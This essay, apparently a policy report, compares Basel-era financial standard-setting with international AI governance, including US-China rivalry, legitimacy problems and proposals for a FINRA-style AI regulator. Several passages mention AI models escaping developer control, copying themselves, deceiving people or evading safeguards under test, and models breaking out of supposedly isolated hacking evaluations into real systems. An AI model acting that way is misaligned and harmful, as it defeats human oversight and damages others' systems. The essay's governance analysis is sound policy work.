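An agreement's overall attractiveness to a government can be modeled as U = V − k(W − V), where V is what the government gains, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much the government cares about the gap. Suppose a common standard is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. If k is 0.5, as it might be for banking, the United States values the agreement at 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 and signs. If k is 3, the value is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and the United States refuses an agreement that would have made it better off. Nobody can measure k, but when both sides gain equally, W − V is zero and the agreement is attractive however bitter the rivalry.

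Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied in 1991 that such worries fade when many countries of similar weight take part, because falling behind one partner then matters less. That condition fits the dozen countries behind Basel I reasonably well, but it offers little reassurance about AI, where two countries host almost all the leading developers.

A second difference is that AI test results can reveal military secrets, while a bank's capital ratio does not. An honest report on a model's hacking abilities shows a rival what the model can do and perhaps how to defeat its safeguards. The US government uses a classified test to decide which models its release framework covers. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.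 This is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Chinese officials an equally good reason to say little.

Governments can also use evaluations against each other. In September 2025 the American centre published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well have been right, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick used them to warn against relying on foreign AI, and a Chinese official is unlikely to have seen the tests as neutral.

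Financial regulators have also clashed over secrecy. For years China kept American inspectors from fully examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors see complete papers in Hong Kong. Delisting would have hurt China because the companies needed American investors.

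Washington has less to offer or withhold in AI. It can sell China chips, but Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip on offer. According to Fudan University, this was partly because American conditions included sending the chips through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and because China does not want to depend on chips that Washington could cut off.

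### The case that rivals can still cooperate

Despite their rivalry, China and the United States still share some interests. An AI model that escapes its developer's control, or that criminals use to attack banks and hospitals, could harm both countries wherever it was made. One scenario behind the May talks was a terrorist group using a frontier model to disrupt the global financial system. Such an attack would hurt both countries, whichever was ahead in AI. The concern is very close to the one that led to the Basel Committee's founding. Both presidents probably also want firm control over the technology for their own reasons.

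Rival states have cooperated before on much more dangerous technology. In 1972, when Cold War tensions had eased somewhat, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their navies. It set out how ships and aircraft should behave near one another and provided for yearly meetings between naval officers, without limiting the size of either fleet. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for regular talks on AI risk, so that officials know one another before they need to manage an emergency.

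In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assessed whether joint work on each safety topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They thought two areas might be suitable: shared protocols, and mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems. This approach is more useful than a general argument for or against cooperation, because the risk depends so much on the topic.

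Scientists from the two countries have agreed on substance too. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others endorsed red lines for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also saw views of the main risks converging across forums.

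Chinese companies have also shown some willingness. Three joined the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised. The three Seoul signatories had published no frameworks by the end of 2025, so the commitments are evidence of interest more than of compliance. But China does have the domestic authority that mattered most in finance. Its regulators already require developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and could probably impose a new duty faster than Congress could.

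China's record on financial standards is the best reply to the pessimists. China adopted the Basel standards because they served its own purposes, and it did not need to trust the United States to do so. An AI standard that helped Beijing control its own developers might spread in the same way. But a demanding AI standard might require a government to slow down the companies it is relying on to catch up, which is harder to accept than a requirement to make its banks safer.

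### Standards that could survive the rivalry

A standard is most likely to succeed if it leaves the two sides' relative positions in AI roughly unchanged, reveals little about either side's best models, and is useful to each government even if the other cheats. The ratings below are judgements based on these three criteria.

| Standard | Effect on who is ahead | What it would reveal | Prospects between the two powers |
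|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for running and recording tests | Almost none | Little | Good |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Little | That something went wrong, and perhaps how | Fair, if they define an incident |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals | Little for closed models; more for Chinese developers that give models away | Some security methods | Fair |
| Human control of major military decisions | Little if both comply | Military systems, if anyone checks | Good as a principle, poor as a verified rule |
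| Sharing results for unreleased models | Could help the side that is behind | A great deal | Poor |
| Common limits on capability or computing power | Large | A great deal, since each side would want to inspect the other | Very poor without new ways to verify |

The standards near the top resemble the Basel Committee's early work on exchanging information, and those at the bottom resemble its capital ratio. Rivalry does the most damage at the step from shared methods to shared limits, which is the central problem for anyone who hopes the institutes will repeat the Committee's history.

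Allies could take that step without China. They share more intelligence and have less to fear from one another's models. But the American export controls of June 2026 also denied access to foreigners from allied countries, so an alliance does not guarantee access. Opponents in every legislature would also object that a limit binding only American and allied developers helped China.

The incident channel is the nearest practical test of technical cooperation. The two governments could agree, for example, to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and its developer cannot stop it within a day. Neither side would lose its lead by following such a rule, and American developers have already publicly disclosed similar break-ins. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

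## Legitimacy failures of financial networks and their AI counterparts

If the United States and China agreed on an AI standard, or a group of allies adopted one without China, it would also affect people in countries that took no part. Bank standards have had this effect for decades. Critics say the Basel Committee left out countries that ended up using its rules, gave large banks too much influence, worked in secret and overlooked the risks behind the 2007–2008 financial crisis. AI bodies could repeat all four failures.

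### Input and output legitimacy

Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) uses Lincoln's phrases to distinguish two reasons for accepting a government's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from government "by the people", in which rules express the preferences of those who must obey them. Output legitimacy comes from government "for the people", in which rules serve the common interest, for example by solving problems that people cannot solve separately.

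Input and output legitimacy are both harder to achieve when decisions have effects abroad. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the government that gave the bank its powers. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", which concerns the quality of the decision-making process, such as its efficiency and whether officials have to account for their decisions.

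The Basel Committee has never had much input legitimacy outside its member countries, so it has depended on good results. Ortino thinks the European Union tolerates private standard-setters with similar weaknesses because their standards seem to work. The crisis greatly weakened the Basel Committee's claim to good results. The AI institute network has hardly any results to judge yet, since it completed its first guidance only in July 2026.

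Legitimacy also affects compliance, because a government that had no say in a standard and sees little benefit from it has good reason to adopt it only on paper.

### Countries without a seat

Until 2009 the Basel Committee's members came from 13 rich countries: the 11 in the Group of Ten, plus Spain and Luxembourg. About 90 other countries had adopted Basel I without helping to write it.

Basel II threatened to make borrowing more expensive in some of these countries. Under Basel I, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to any private company. Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default, and those estimates tend to be higher for borrowers in poor countries. Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a company in such a country. With a risk weight of 100% and a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs $8 million of capital. If its own model doubles the weight,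 it needs $16 million. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than debt, the extra $8 million adds $800,000 a year to the cost of the loan, and the bank has to charge 0.8 percentage points more interest to cover it. In a recession the model would raise the weight again, which would give the bank a reason to lend less when the country most needs the money.

Claessens, Underhill and Zhang (2008), in *The political economy of Basle II*, concluded that Basel II was likely to make foreign finance scarcer and more expensive for developing countries, and might well make its supply less stable. They argued that the accord mainly served powerful market players and that developing countries had very little influence on it. An earlier version, *The political economy of global financial governance* (2006), warned that borrowing at home could also become more expensive. *The New Basel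 Capital Accord and Developing Countries*, a United Nations University working paper, had made a similar forecast about international borrowing. Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003), in *The Political Economy of Basle II*, objected that the proposal ignored the benefits of diversification. A bank that lends in many countries is less likely to see all its loans go bad at once, so its loans to poor countries may add less risk than they seem to.

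These were forecasts, and the financial crisis disrupted international lending soon after banks began using Basel II. This makes it hard to tell how much of the predicted cost the accord caused.

Several of the excluded countries objected at the time. Lall (2011), in *From failure to failure*, reports that the Reserve Bank of India expected a "significant increase" in capital charges for banks in developing countries. The People's Bank of China thought the draft basically met the needs of large, complex banks in the Group of Ten. When five large developing countries complained at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

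Low-income and lower-middle-income countries seem just as likely as richer ones to implement the standards, according to Jones, in *Banking Standards and Low Income Countries*. Even if nobody made them do so, their adoption is weak evidence that they thought the standards suited them, because many adopted them for their reputation or to satisfy foreign regulators.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives the best-known figure on exclusion in AI governance. It looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The later figures below use the UN's 193 member states and membership lists from 2026.

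| Arrangement | UN members taking part | UN members outside |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the seven initiatives, 2024 | 75 | 118 |
| Institute network | 35, counting every EU country | 158 |
| New Delhi Declaration | At most 92 | At least 101 |
| Paris Declaration | 9 | 184 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 | 0 |

Every country now has a place in at least one AI forum, but that forum writes no standards. The network, which does write guidance, has no members from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East, and only Kenya from Africa. Sierra Leone and Bahrain make the Paris Declaration a little more varied. The Dutch government's text gives the network a role in making test methods and results "accessible to countries across different regions", but it does not offer those countries a say in choosing the methods.

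AI standards could impose costs on outsiders, as Basel II threatened to. Suppose the network's members agreed that developers should not publish the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. A company in Toronto could pay for access to a closed model instead. A hospital in Dhaka that runs a free model on its own computers might not be able to afford access, although it would also benefit if fewer criminals had such models. People in Dhaka might accept that trade-off, but nobody would have consulted them about it.

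There is still a serious argument for a small group. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, note that so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They set questions of legitimacy aside here, but also mention that countries left out of drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions refused to ratify them because they thought the process lacked legitimacy. Such refusals matter more for rules that need many countries, such as a duty to report incidents or to stop the spread of dangerous model files, than for rules that only a developer's home country has to enforce.

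### Industry influence on Basel II

Large banks got much of what they wanted from Basel II, above all the right to use their own models. Lall traces this to the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large international banks. In November 1997, the IIF began pressing for recognition of banks' own risk systems. Economists at the Bank of England warned the following year of "significant hurdles", and the Basel Committee's first draft, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. But the IIF had set up a committee to advise on the new accord before negotiations began, and the IIF's managing director was a close friend of the Basel Committee's chairman. By the middle of 2000, every member of the Basel Committee accepted internal models, and the 2001 draft described them in detail.

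Small American banks joined the debate only after that draft appeared. An official of one of their associations told Lall that the approach was "already set in stone". Lall concludes that timing mattered more than money. A choice becomes hard to reverse once regulators have built a draft around it and banks have bought new systems, so those who join the debate first have an advantage. He expects the advantage to disappear if legislators who understand the subject can reject the result, but thinks capital rules are usually too technical for that.

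A 2006 impact study found that minimum capital could fall by up to 26.7% for banks using the advanced models, while it would rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard method. Banks also won lower weights for securitised assets, bundles of loans that banks split into slices and sell. The 1999 draft gave the top-rated slices a weight of 20%, and the final text lowered this to 7% for banks with advanced models. This cut the minimum capital on $1 billion of these slices from $16 million to $5.6 million. Rated securitised assets later caused some of the largest losses of the crisis.

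Kevin Young, who studied lobbying campaigns in five countries and internationally, thinks "capture" is too simple a description. Young (2010), *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, found several cases of real influence, but no single condition sufficient to produce it. A campaign's success depended heavily on whether businesses disagreed with one another. Young added in a later article that lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always get their way, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

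Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked records to examine how banks may influence regulators. They compared the positions of American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators on Basel II and III with those of their countries' banks. If a country's largest banks opposed a proposal, the probability that its regulator also opposed it rose by 30%. The effect was greater when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign rivals. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where together they held a larger share of the market.

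The researchers found that regulators' support for large banks was strongest among those who had worked at large banks themselves. It did not depend on how important the banks were to the economy, as it might have if regulators sided with them because their failure would endanger the whole economy. The researchers admit that they cannot completely separate the possible explanations. They also found that the Committee had weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals they examined, which they attribute partly to its need for unanimity.

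Lall and Young disagree less than they seem to. Lall concentrates on important provisions that the banks won, while Young examines how reliably lobbying works across many campaigns. Both could accept that the banks succeeded on internal models, which probably had the largest effect on how much capital large banks had to hold. Lall sees a similar pattern in Basel III, and repeats in *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global Financial Governance* that large international banks gained most from the changes to the early proposals. The banks weakened the reform but could not stop it, and Basel III still raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets.

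### AI companies as authors, signatories and testers

AI developers are involved at more stages than the banks were. They wrote the first safety frameworks and then signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Declaration, whereas banks do not sign Basel standards. They test their own models and, in most countries, decide whether outsiders may test them too. In 2023 four large companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has helped to fund outside research on testing. The evaluator METR has said it accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. A group that depends on developers for access has some reason to keep on good terms with them. Officials have considered an industry-funded American standards body, which would make a similar problem permanent.

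Lall's argument about timing also applies, because developers were already setting their own thresholds when California and the EU wrote their rules, and making that practice compulsory was easier than choosing common limits. But legislators debated these rules in public, which Lall would expect to reduce the companies' advantage, and the EU asked independent experts to draft its code of practice.

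Roberts and colleagues see a basic conflict of interest when companies write the rules, because companies gain the least from strict ones. They give the example of the Partnership on AI, a forum that technology companies, researchers and civil society groups set up in 2016. The digital rights organisation Access Now left in 2020 after concluding that the forum had failed to change the attitudes of its member companies.

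Regulators cannot simply exclude developers, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Banks also had a fair complaint about Basel I, which treated a loan to a strong company like a loan to a weak one. A regulator can limit companies' influence by asking them for evidence but having someone else write the rule. Young's findings suggest that disagreements between companies may also help. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 while several technology trade groups opposed it, so legislators did not face a united industry.

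### Closed meetings and confidential tests

The Basel Committee negotiated Basel II in private meetings and, according to Lall, published no record of who attended, what they discussed or which outside interests they consulted. Haselmann and colleagues note that the committee does not release minutes even after adopting a standard, so they had to rely on leaks.

Germany's position on output floors is one example of what the public could not follow. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, a senior official at the German central bank, called output floors "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he listed avoiding an output floor among Germany's aims for the negotiations. Both speeches were public, but there was no public record of what Germany argued in Basel between them.

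Legislators usually saw a Basel text only after the Committee had finished it. They could still change it, as the European Parliament did, but the Committee could then give their country a worse grade because its elected representatives had disagreed with its officials. Peer pressure and democracy conflict in such cases. Legislators could use their power without breaking an agreement if they debated their country's position before officials negotiated it.

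Regulators can concede a point more easily in private, where bankers at home will not hear about it the same day, and a careless public remark about a weak bank could start a run. But secrecy about individual banks is not always necessary. In May 2009 American regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks, including estimates of each bank's losses in a deeper recession. The results did not cause a run, probably in part because the government had promised to provide capital where needed.

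Secrecy in AI mostly concerns test results. Developers usually let outsiders test unreleased models only under confidentiality agreements. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. The network withheld the names of the models in its third joint test. In 2026 the American government reportedly told its centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. When a report lists few findings, readers can't tell whether the model was safe, the testers had little time, or someone removed other findings.

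The Paris signatories promise a public repository for their evaluation work, which could include testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. It would cover only non-sensitive findings, but the declaration does not assign anyone to decide which findings are sensitive, and the developer has the most to gain from defining "sensitive" broadly.

Some results really are dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. But an institute could safely publish a few facts about every test:

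- the model and version, and when the test took place
- how many days the testers had, and whether they could see the model without its safeguards
- which kinds of risk they tested
- whether they found a serious problem, and whether the developer fixed it before release
- whether the developer could change or block the published findings

A legislator could learn a good deal from this list without seeing any technical secrets. The second item alone would show whether an institute had three days or three weeks with a model. Institutes without legal powers might have to write these disclosures into their access agreements. If a developer refused, the institute could at least publish the refusal.

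### Shared blind spots

Before 2008 many regulators and bankers relied on the same methods, including value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. Lall describes how the American bank Bankers Trust exceeded its estimate on five days in one quarter around the end of 1998. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the bank should have expected less than one such day. If losses on different days were independent, the chance of five or more was roughly one in 2,000.

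In December 1998 the International Monetary Fund criticised value-at-risk models for paying "insufficient attention" to extreme events. Lall found that no one on the Basel Committee questioned their continued use the following year. Ortino links such failures to gaps in policymakers' understanding of new financial products and to a widespread belief that markets worked best when left alone. Despite its early criticism of the models, the IMF also failed to foresee the crisis. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office blamed this partly on groupthink.

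Ortino also quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who thinks, by contrast, that economists and finance experts would have written much stricter rules if the task had been left to them. On this account, the problem was the banks' influence rather than the experts' training. Griffith-Jones and Persaud's idea of a "capture of minds", in which regulators come to see risk much as the banks do, can combine the two explanations. The warnings about value-at-risk support this combination, since some experts knew about the weakness but the people writing the rules did not act on it.

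Common standards can make a shared mistake worse. If each country uses its own method, one may notice a danger the others miss. Haselmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who argues that harmonised rules can amplify regulators' errors and push banks towards similar strategies.

The AI evaluation community is small, and its members often move between the same developers, institutes and non-profits. The American and British institutes both concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, and the British one no longer covers bias. Roberts and colleagues report a long-running disagreement over priorities, with some scholars focusing on possible threats to humanity's existence. People who worry more about discrimination, lost jobs or the concentration of economic power may find that few of the institutes' tests address those problems.

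The record is more mixed than this suggests, since the joint tests have covered privacy, fraud and copyright as well as hacking, in several languages. In December 2025 the British institute reported that about a third of people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. There are also good reasons to specialise, because governments already have agencies for data protection and employment, while few other bodies can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

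Evaluators may have a more worrying blind spot within the risks they do study. In 2026, they tested models for dangerous hacking abilities in set-ups that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the set-ups let the models break into real organisations' systems. Most current tests also examine one model at a time, so evaluators may learn little about how thousands of agents from different developers interact. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake when they checked the safety of each bank but paid too little attention to the system as a whole.

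Adding more evaluators with the same background would not help much. An institute could instead pay a separate team to argue that its main tests measure the wrong things, and publish the team's objections with the results. Economists from outside banking, hospital staff or fraud investigators might notice risks that a machine-learning specialist would miss.

### The repairs that finance tried

The most visible repair was wider membership. The Basel Committee grew from 13 to 27 member jurisdictions in 2009, admitting Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea in March, and Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey in June. The FSB opened to the main emerging economies the same year.

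Large emerging economies appear to have gained real influence, since the FSB gave their banks extra time in 2015. China's good grades also fit the idea that countries comply more readily with rules they help to write. But no low-income country joined. Ortino thinks the reforms left other basic problems in place, including the disproportionate influence of some jurisdictions and the risk of capture. Lall's evidence on Basel III supports him, because banks weakened that agreement after the new members joined.

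In 2011, the FSB set up six regional consultative groups, which bring its members together with authorities from about 70 non-member jurisdictions. Henrique Choer Moraes assesses the groups in *Rethinking Stakeholder Participation in Global Governance*, edited by Pauwelyn, Maggetti and colleagues. The groups' clearest success was getting the decline of correspondent banking onto the FSB's agenda. In correspondent banking, a large bank makes international payments on behalf of a smaller foreign one. Large banks were ending these relationships, which threatened to cut some countries off from trade and from money sent home by workers abroad.

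Moraes also finds that non-members still have much less influence than members, and that only some regions have the staff and planning to use their access well. The regional bodies linked to the Financial Action Task Force seem to spend most of their effort checking compliance with its standards rather than shaping them. He concludes that outsiders are still better off with such groups than without them. The FSB evidently wants more from its own groups, since in August 2026 it appointed the governor of the Saudi central bank to advise on how to strengthen their contribution.

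Public consultation often came too late to work as well as it should have. Small banks and developing countries sent thoughtful comments on Basel II in 2001, after the Committee had accepted internal models. In 2010 associations of credit unions and small American banks again objected to internal models, almost a year after the Committee had decided to keep them. A consultation before the first draft, on which problem to solve and which approaches to consider, would have given them a better chance of influencing the rules. Publishing the responses still helped outsiders hold the Committee to account, since researchers could later compare what banks had asked for with what they got.

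Impact studies were probably the most useful remedy for misleading claims. They showed that Basel II would cut capital at the largest banks, contrary to the Committee's stated aim, and led American regulators to delay it. For Basel III, the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would reduce economic output by 3.1% over about five years. An official study estimated the loss at 0.38%. Better evidence limited what lobbyists could credibly say, but the Committee still chose a lower minimum than many economists wanted.

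AI bodies could adopt a version of each repair without a treaty or new legal powers.

| Repair | What an AI body could do now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wider membership | Offer network seats to India and Brazil, which already sit on the financial bodies | They may not want to join, or may lack a suitable institute |
| Regional groups | Set up groups for Africa, Latin America and South Asia, with a right to put items on the agenda | Money for staff, travel and computing |
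| Public consultation | Ask for views before drafting the next guidance, and publish the replies | Companies can afford to answer far more often than small charities |
| Impact studies | Try out draft methods on several models and languages, and estimate the cost to small developers | Developers hold much of the data |

The regional groups look like the best place to start. They would need no change in the network's membership, and countries could suggest tests for problems they already face, such as scams in local languages. The network would have to pay for some of the work, because a country with a seat may not have much influence without staff and computing power. Kenya has taken part in the joint tests, which included Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models itself.

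Global health offers another remedy for industry influence. Since 2016, the World Health Organization has had separate rules for companies, foundations, universities and charities. It also checks outside groups for conflicts of interest before working with them and keeps a public register. Another chapter in the book by Pauwelyn and colleagues finds that the organisation has applied these rules weakly. An AI institute could still copy the register cheaply, listing which developers its staff used to work for and what money or free computing its outside testers had received.

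### Whether small groups are worth the cost

More members usually make agreement harder, especially if each one has a veto. Suppose every member of a group independently has a 5% chance of blocking a proposal. The chance that nobody blocks it is:

*0.95ⁿ*

where n is the number of members. This gives about 60% for the network's ten members, 51% for the 13 jurisdictions that wrote Basel II, and 25% for the 27 that finished Basel III. With all 193 UN members it is practically zero.

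Scharpf argues that consensus has excellent input legitimacy, because nobody has to follow a rule they rejected, but that it may prevent a group from adopting any effective solution. Another danger is that consensus produces a weak text. All 193 of UNESCO's members at the time adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, partly because it demanded so little, but Roberts and colleagues report that by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice.

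The calculation exaggerates the problem, though, because real members bargain rather than decide independently. Basel III, with 27 jurisdictions, took much less time to agree than Basel II had with 13. The later dispute over the output floor was mainly between American and European members, so excluding Brazil or India would not have settled it.

Pauwelyn and colleagues argue that wider participation can slow a decision but make it more effective, because the group has better information and those who must carry out the decision are more likely to support it. A small group can get this benefit and still make the final decision, without giving every participant a veto, if outsiders can propose subjects, comment before the first draft and receive a published answer to their objections. The FSB's regional groups do part of this, and an AI network could do more.

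How much say outsiders should have also depends on what the group is deciding. Ten institutes can reasonably agree on how to keep test logs, because a country that dislikes their method can use another. Decisions about which models people elsewhere may download, or which foreign hospitals can use a powerful model to find flaws in their software, affect outsiders far more directly. If the network's members want to move from testing methods to limits on models, they should bring in more countries before they choose the limits. Otherwise the new members, like the small banks in 2001, would be commenting on a decision others had already made.

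## Proposals to copy financial institutions for AI

Better consultation and wider membership would not give the AI institutes any new powers. Some proposals go further and would copy a whole financial institution. Most of these would create one or two of the conditions that lead to compliance with financial standards, and would work only if other conditions already existed.

| Proposal | Financial model | What it would supply | What it depends on |
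|---|---|---|---|
| American standards body that developers pay for | FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers | Expert staff, and a dominant home jurisdiction that enforces a standard | A US government willing to make the tests compulsory |
| Independent board for AI audit standards | International accounting standards | Shared expertise | Governments or investors that insist on an audit |
| Stability board for AI | FSB | Peer pressure among governments | National regulators with powers, and standards to monitor |
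| Certification of countries | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Market penalties, through trade | Large economies willing to refuse trade |
| Safety buffers that rise with AI progress | Basel III | A common measure for regulators and investors | Data that developers do not yet report |

### Hassabis's plan

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation funded by brokers. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that can approve, edit or veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). American lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that these organisations can investigate, fine and expel their members, and that most brokers can hardly do business outside FINRA.

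Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. His company would be subject to it. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. It would test whether they could hack or help with biological weapons, and whether they deceived people or tried to get round safeguards. Where security was at stake, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

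Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) led with.

The voluntary stage would add little except money to what the AI institutes already do. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still count as participating. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio wants "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns more generally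 against letting voluntary commitments replace law indefinitely.

The compulsory stage would matter much more. It would give the country that hosts most of the leading developers a domestic authority with the power to enforce a standard, which seems to have been the most important condition in banking. Foreign developers would also have to pass if they wanted American customers. In 1987, the prospect of a similar condition under the proposed Anglo-American capital rules helped bring other countries into Basel I. Kahn compares this to drug safety, where many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. He also notes that such a body would have no power over a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

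### The Treasury's version

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, Claims Journal reported in July. The plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do about AI developers, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then a listed company.

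Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the Treasury still wanted a FINRA for AI, but that the body would now report to a Treasury official.

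The idea has unusually broad support for a proposal so far from adoption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes licensing but preferred the plan to direct government regulation. Companies may like it partly because the alternative in June was an export control order that wasn't based on any published standard.

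### Objections and replies

In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that a body like FINRA for AI could be reasonable, but that its success will depend on how it deals with five unresolved problems. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST.

- **Independence:** developers would pay the body that judges them, much as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that misjudged their securities before 2008.
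- **National security:** a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings could be secrets in themselves. FINRA has never had to handle anything like this.
- **Legitimacy:** allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. The public would not trust it if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
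- **Access and talent:** developers now decide release by release what outsiders may test, and they employ most of the people who know how to do it.
- **Measurement:** besides the unsettled science of testing, there are few means of turning a result into a decision about a model's release.

Under one proposal, only neutral funders would pay to define "safe" and "tested", while the industry could fund shared testing equipment.

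FINRA's record supports the worry about independence. Kahn cites a consulting firm, SLCG, which looked at FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

The most detailed answer to such objections comes from Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, though he does not name the three critics. He would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry, and a candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both groups of governors. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any single developer. A levy of 0.1% on, say, $400 billion of computing would raise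 $400 million a year, 40 times the American AI centre's allocation. That would easily cover the salaries of about $1 million that Thomas thinks good engineers would expect.

Thomas proposes solving the access problem by law. Every developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body, which would also test models that companies use only internally. If the body failed to write a rule that the supervising agency had requested, the agency could write one itself.

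Thomas's answer on security makes the legitimacy problem worse. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them, partly because their staff could not get American security clearances. The United States and Britain also wrote the first draft of Basel I by themselves, but the other members of the Basel Committee then had a say in the final text. In the long run, Thomas favours a suggestion from Google that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would depend heavily on the home country's competence, as the division of work between bank supervisors did with BCCI and Landsbanki.

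The deeper disagreement is over whether the president would control an AI regulator. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of almost all federal agencies at will. Gadinis concludes that any AI regulator would answer to the White House. Thomas replies that a private board would not, because only the board could remove its members. But American courts do not let a private body's rules bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and some courts think the agency must also be able to edit them. The Cato Institute adds that the SEC has gradually taken over more decisions from the bodies it supervises. A president who controlled the agency could therefore block a strict rule without dismissing anyone from the board. Thomas would limit this power with public comment, written reasons and appeals to the courts, which would be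 more likely to delay a hostile president than to stop him.

In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises for AI, Graham Steele (2026) sees a self-regulatory body as at most one part of AI regulation and worries about a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. This seems right for Hassabis's first stage, in which companies would join voluntarily. The objection is weaker against Thomas's version, in which a private body carries out public regulation.

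### Accounting standards as an alternative

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would model AI governance on accounting instead. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years it operated somewhat like a private club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members, who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation, replaced the committee. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

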